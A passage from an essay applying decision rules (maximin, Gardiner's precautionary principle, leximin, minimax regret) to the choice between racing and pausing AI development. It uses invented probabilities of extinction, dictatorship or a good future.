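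Maximin supports neither conclusion. In the invented example, both racing and pausing could end in extinction or dictatorship. The worst outcome of both options is dictatorship if *v* is negative and extinction if *v* is positive. The options therefore tie, even though one of them makes the worst outcome three times as likely.

The philosopher John Rawls, who made the rule famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), did not recommend it for every decision. He used it to argue for principles of justice that people would choose if they didn't know what place they would have in society. He thought it made sense when three conditions held:

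- The person choosing has good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities.
- They care very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin would guarantee them.
- The other options could have results that they could hardly accept.

The choice between racing and pausing meets only some of the conditions that favor maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. The probabilities are unreliable, and both options could have unacceptable results. But maximin is attractive when it guarantees a tolerable minimum, and neither racing nor pausing offers one. Since the worst case is extinction or endless tyranny, people have good reason to care about their chances of getting something better.

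Stephen Gardiner adapted Rawls's conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), which considers when governments should take precautions against threats such as climate change. He added that the outcomes considered must be realistic. Without this requirement, anyone could defeat any proposal by inventing a far-fetched disaster it might cause.

The requirement can break the tie, but only if people agree on what is realistic. Gardiner does not define this as a percentage. Ignoring every outcome with a probability below 5% would remove the 3% chance of extinction under pausing in the first invented table. If *v* were positive, pausing would then be safer, because its worst remaining outcome would be a dictatorship that was better than extinction. If *v* were negative, dictatorship would still be the worst outcome of both options, and they would tie again.

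Someone who ignored every outcome with a probability below 12% would have to choose racing, since dictatorship under pausing would be the only catastrophe left to consider. Few people would call a 10% chance of extinction unrealistic, but the example shows how much the choice depends on where the threshold is set. Applying a threshold also requires probabilities, which the rule was meant to avoid.

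A better use of Gardiner's idea would be to look for an option that made both catastrophes unrealistic, because maximin would then be a reason to choose it. A pause with a working ban on automated armies might come closer to this than any other available option, but only while it lasted.

### Second-worst outcomes and regret

When the worst outcomes of two options tie, we can compare the second-worst, and then the third-worst if necessary. Philosophers call this rule leximin. If *v* is −1, dictatorship is as bad as a good future is good. Racing and pausing then tie at every step, because under both the worst outcome is dictatorship, the second-worst is extinction and the best is a good future.

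Even a small difference would then determine the choice. If the delay from pausing made a good future worth 0.99 instead of 1, leximin would rank racing above pausing, even if racing carried a 90% chance of extinction and pausing a 1% chance. This is a good reason not to use leximin here.

Choosing whichever option makes the worst outcome least likely looks more sensible, but this rule suits only someone who thinks dictatorship is incomparably worse than extinction. Under it, any increase in the risk of extinction is acceptable if it makes dictatorship even slightly less likely. With *v* at −1 and the first set of invented numbers, the rule means racing, because the risk of dictatorship is 10% with racing and 15% with pausing.

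The rule of minimax regret compares what each choice might cost us. Regret here means the difference between the result we get and the result we would have got by choosing the better option. For each option, we find the largest regret it could cause, and we choose the option for which that figure is smaller. With *v* still at −1, these are the cases that matter most:

| What would happen | Regret from racing | Regret from pausing |
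|---|---|---|
| Racing leads to extinction, pausing to a good future | 1 | 0 |
| Racing leads to a good future, pausing to extinction | 0 | 1 |
| Racing leads to a good future, pausing to dictatorship | 0 | 2 |
| Racing leads to dictatorship, pausing to a good future | 2 | 0 |

The largest regret is 2 for both racing and pausing, so this is another tie. Ruling out either of the last two cases would break it. Someone sure that racing would never cause a dictatorship that pausing would have prevented could cross out the last row, which would lower the largest regret from racing to 1 and make racing the better choice. Someone sure that pausing would never cause a dictatorship that racing would have prevented could cross out the second-to-last row and choose to pause.

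Neither racing nor pausing is certain to prevent dictatorship. A pause could let a national leader gain control of every large data centre, and a race could give one executive an army. Each choice could therefore lead to a dictatorship that the other would have avoided, which leaves their worst-case regrets tied. Multiplying each regret by its probability and adding up the results can break the tie, but this always ranks the options in the same order as their expected values. Someone who turned to regret because they distrusted the probabilities would still have to estimate how much a pause changes the risk of dictatorship.
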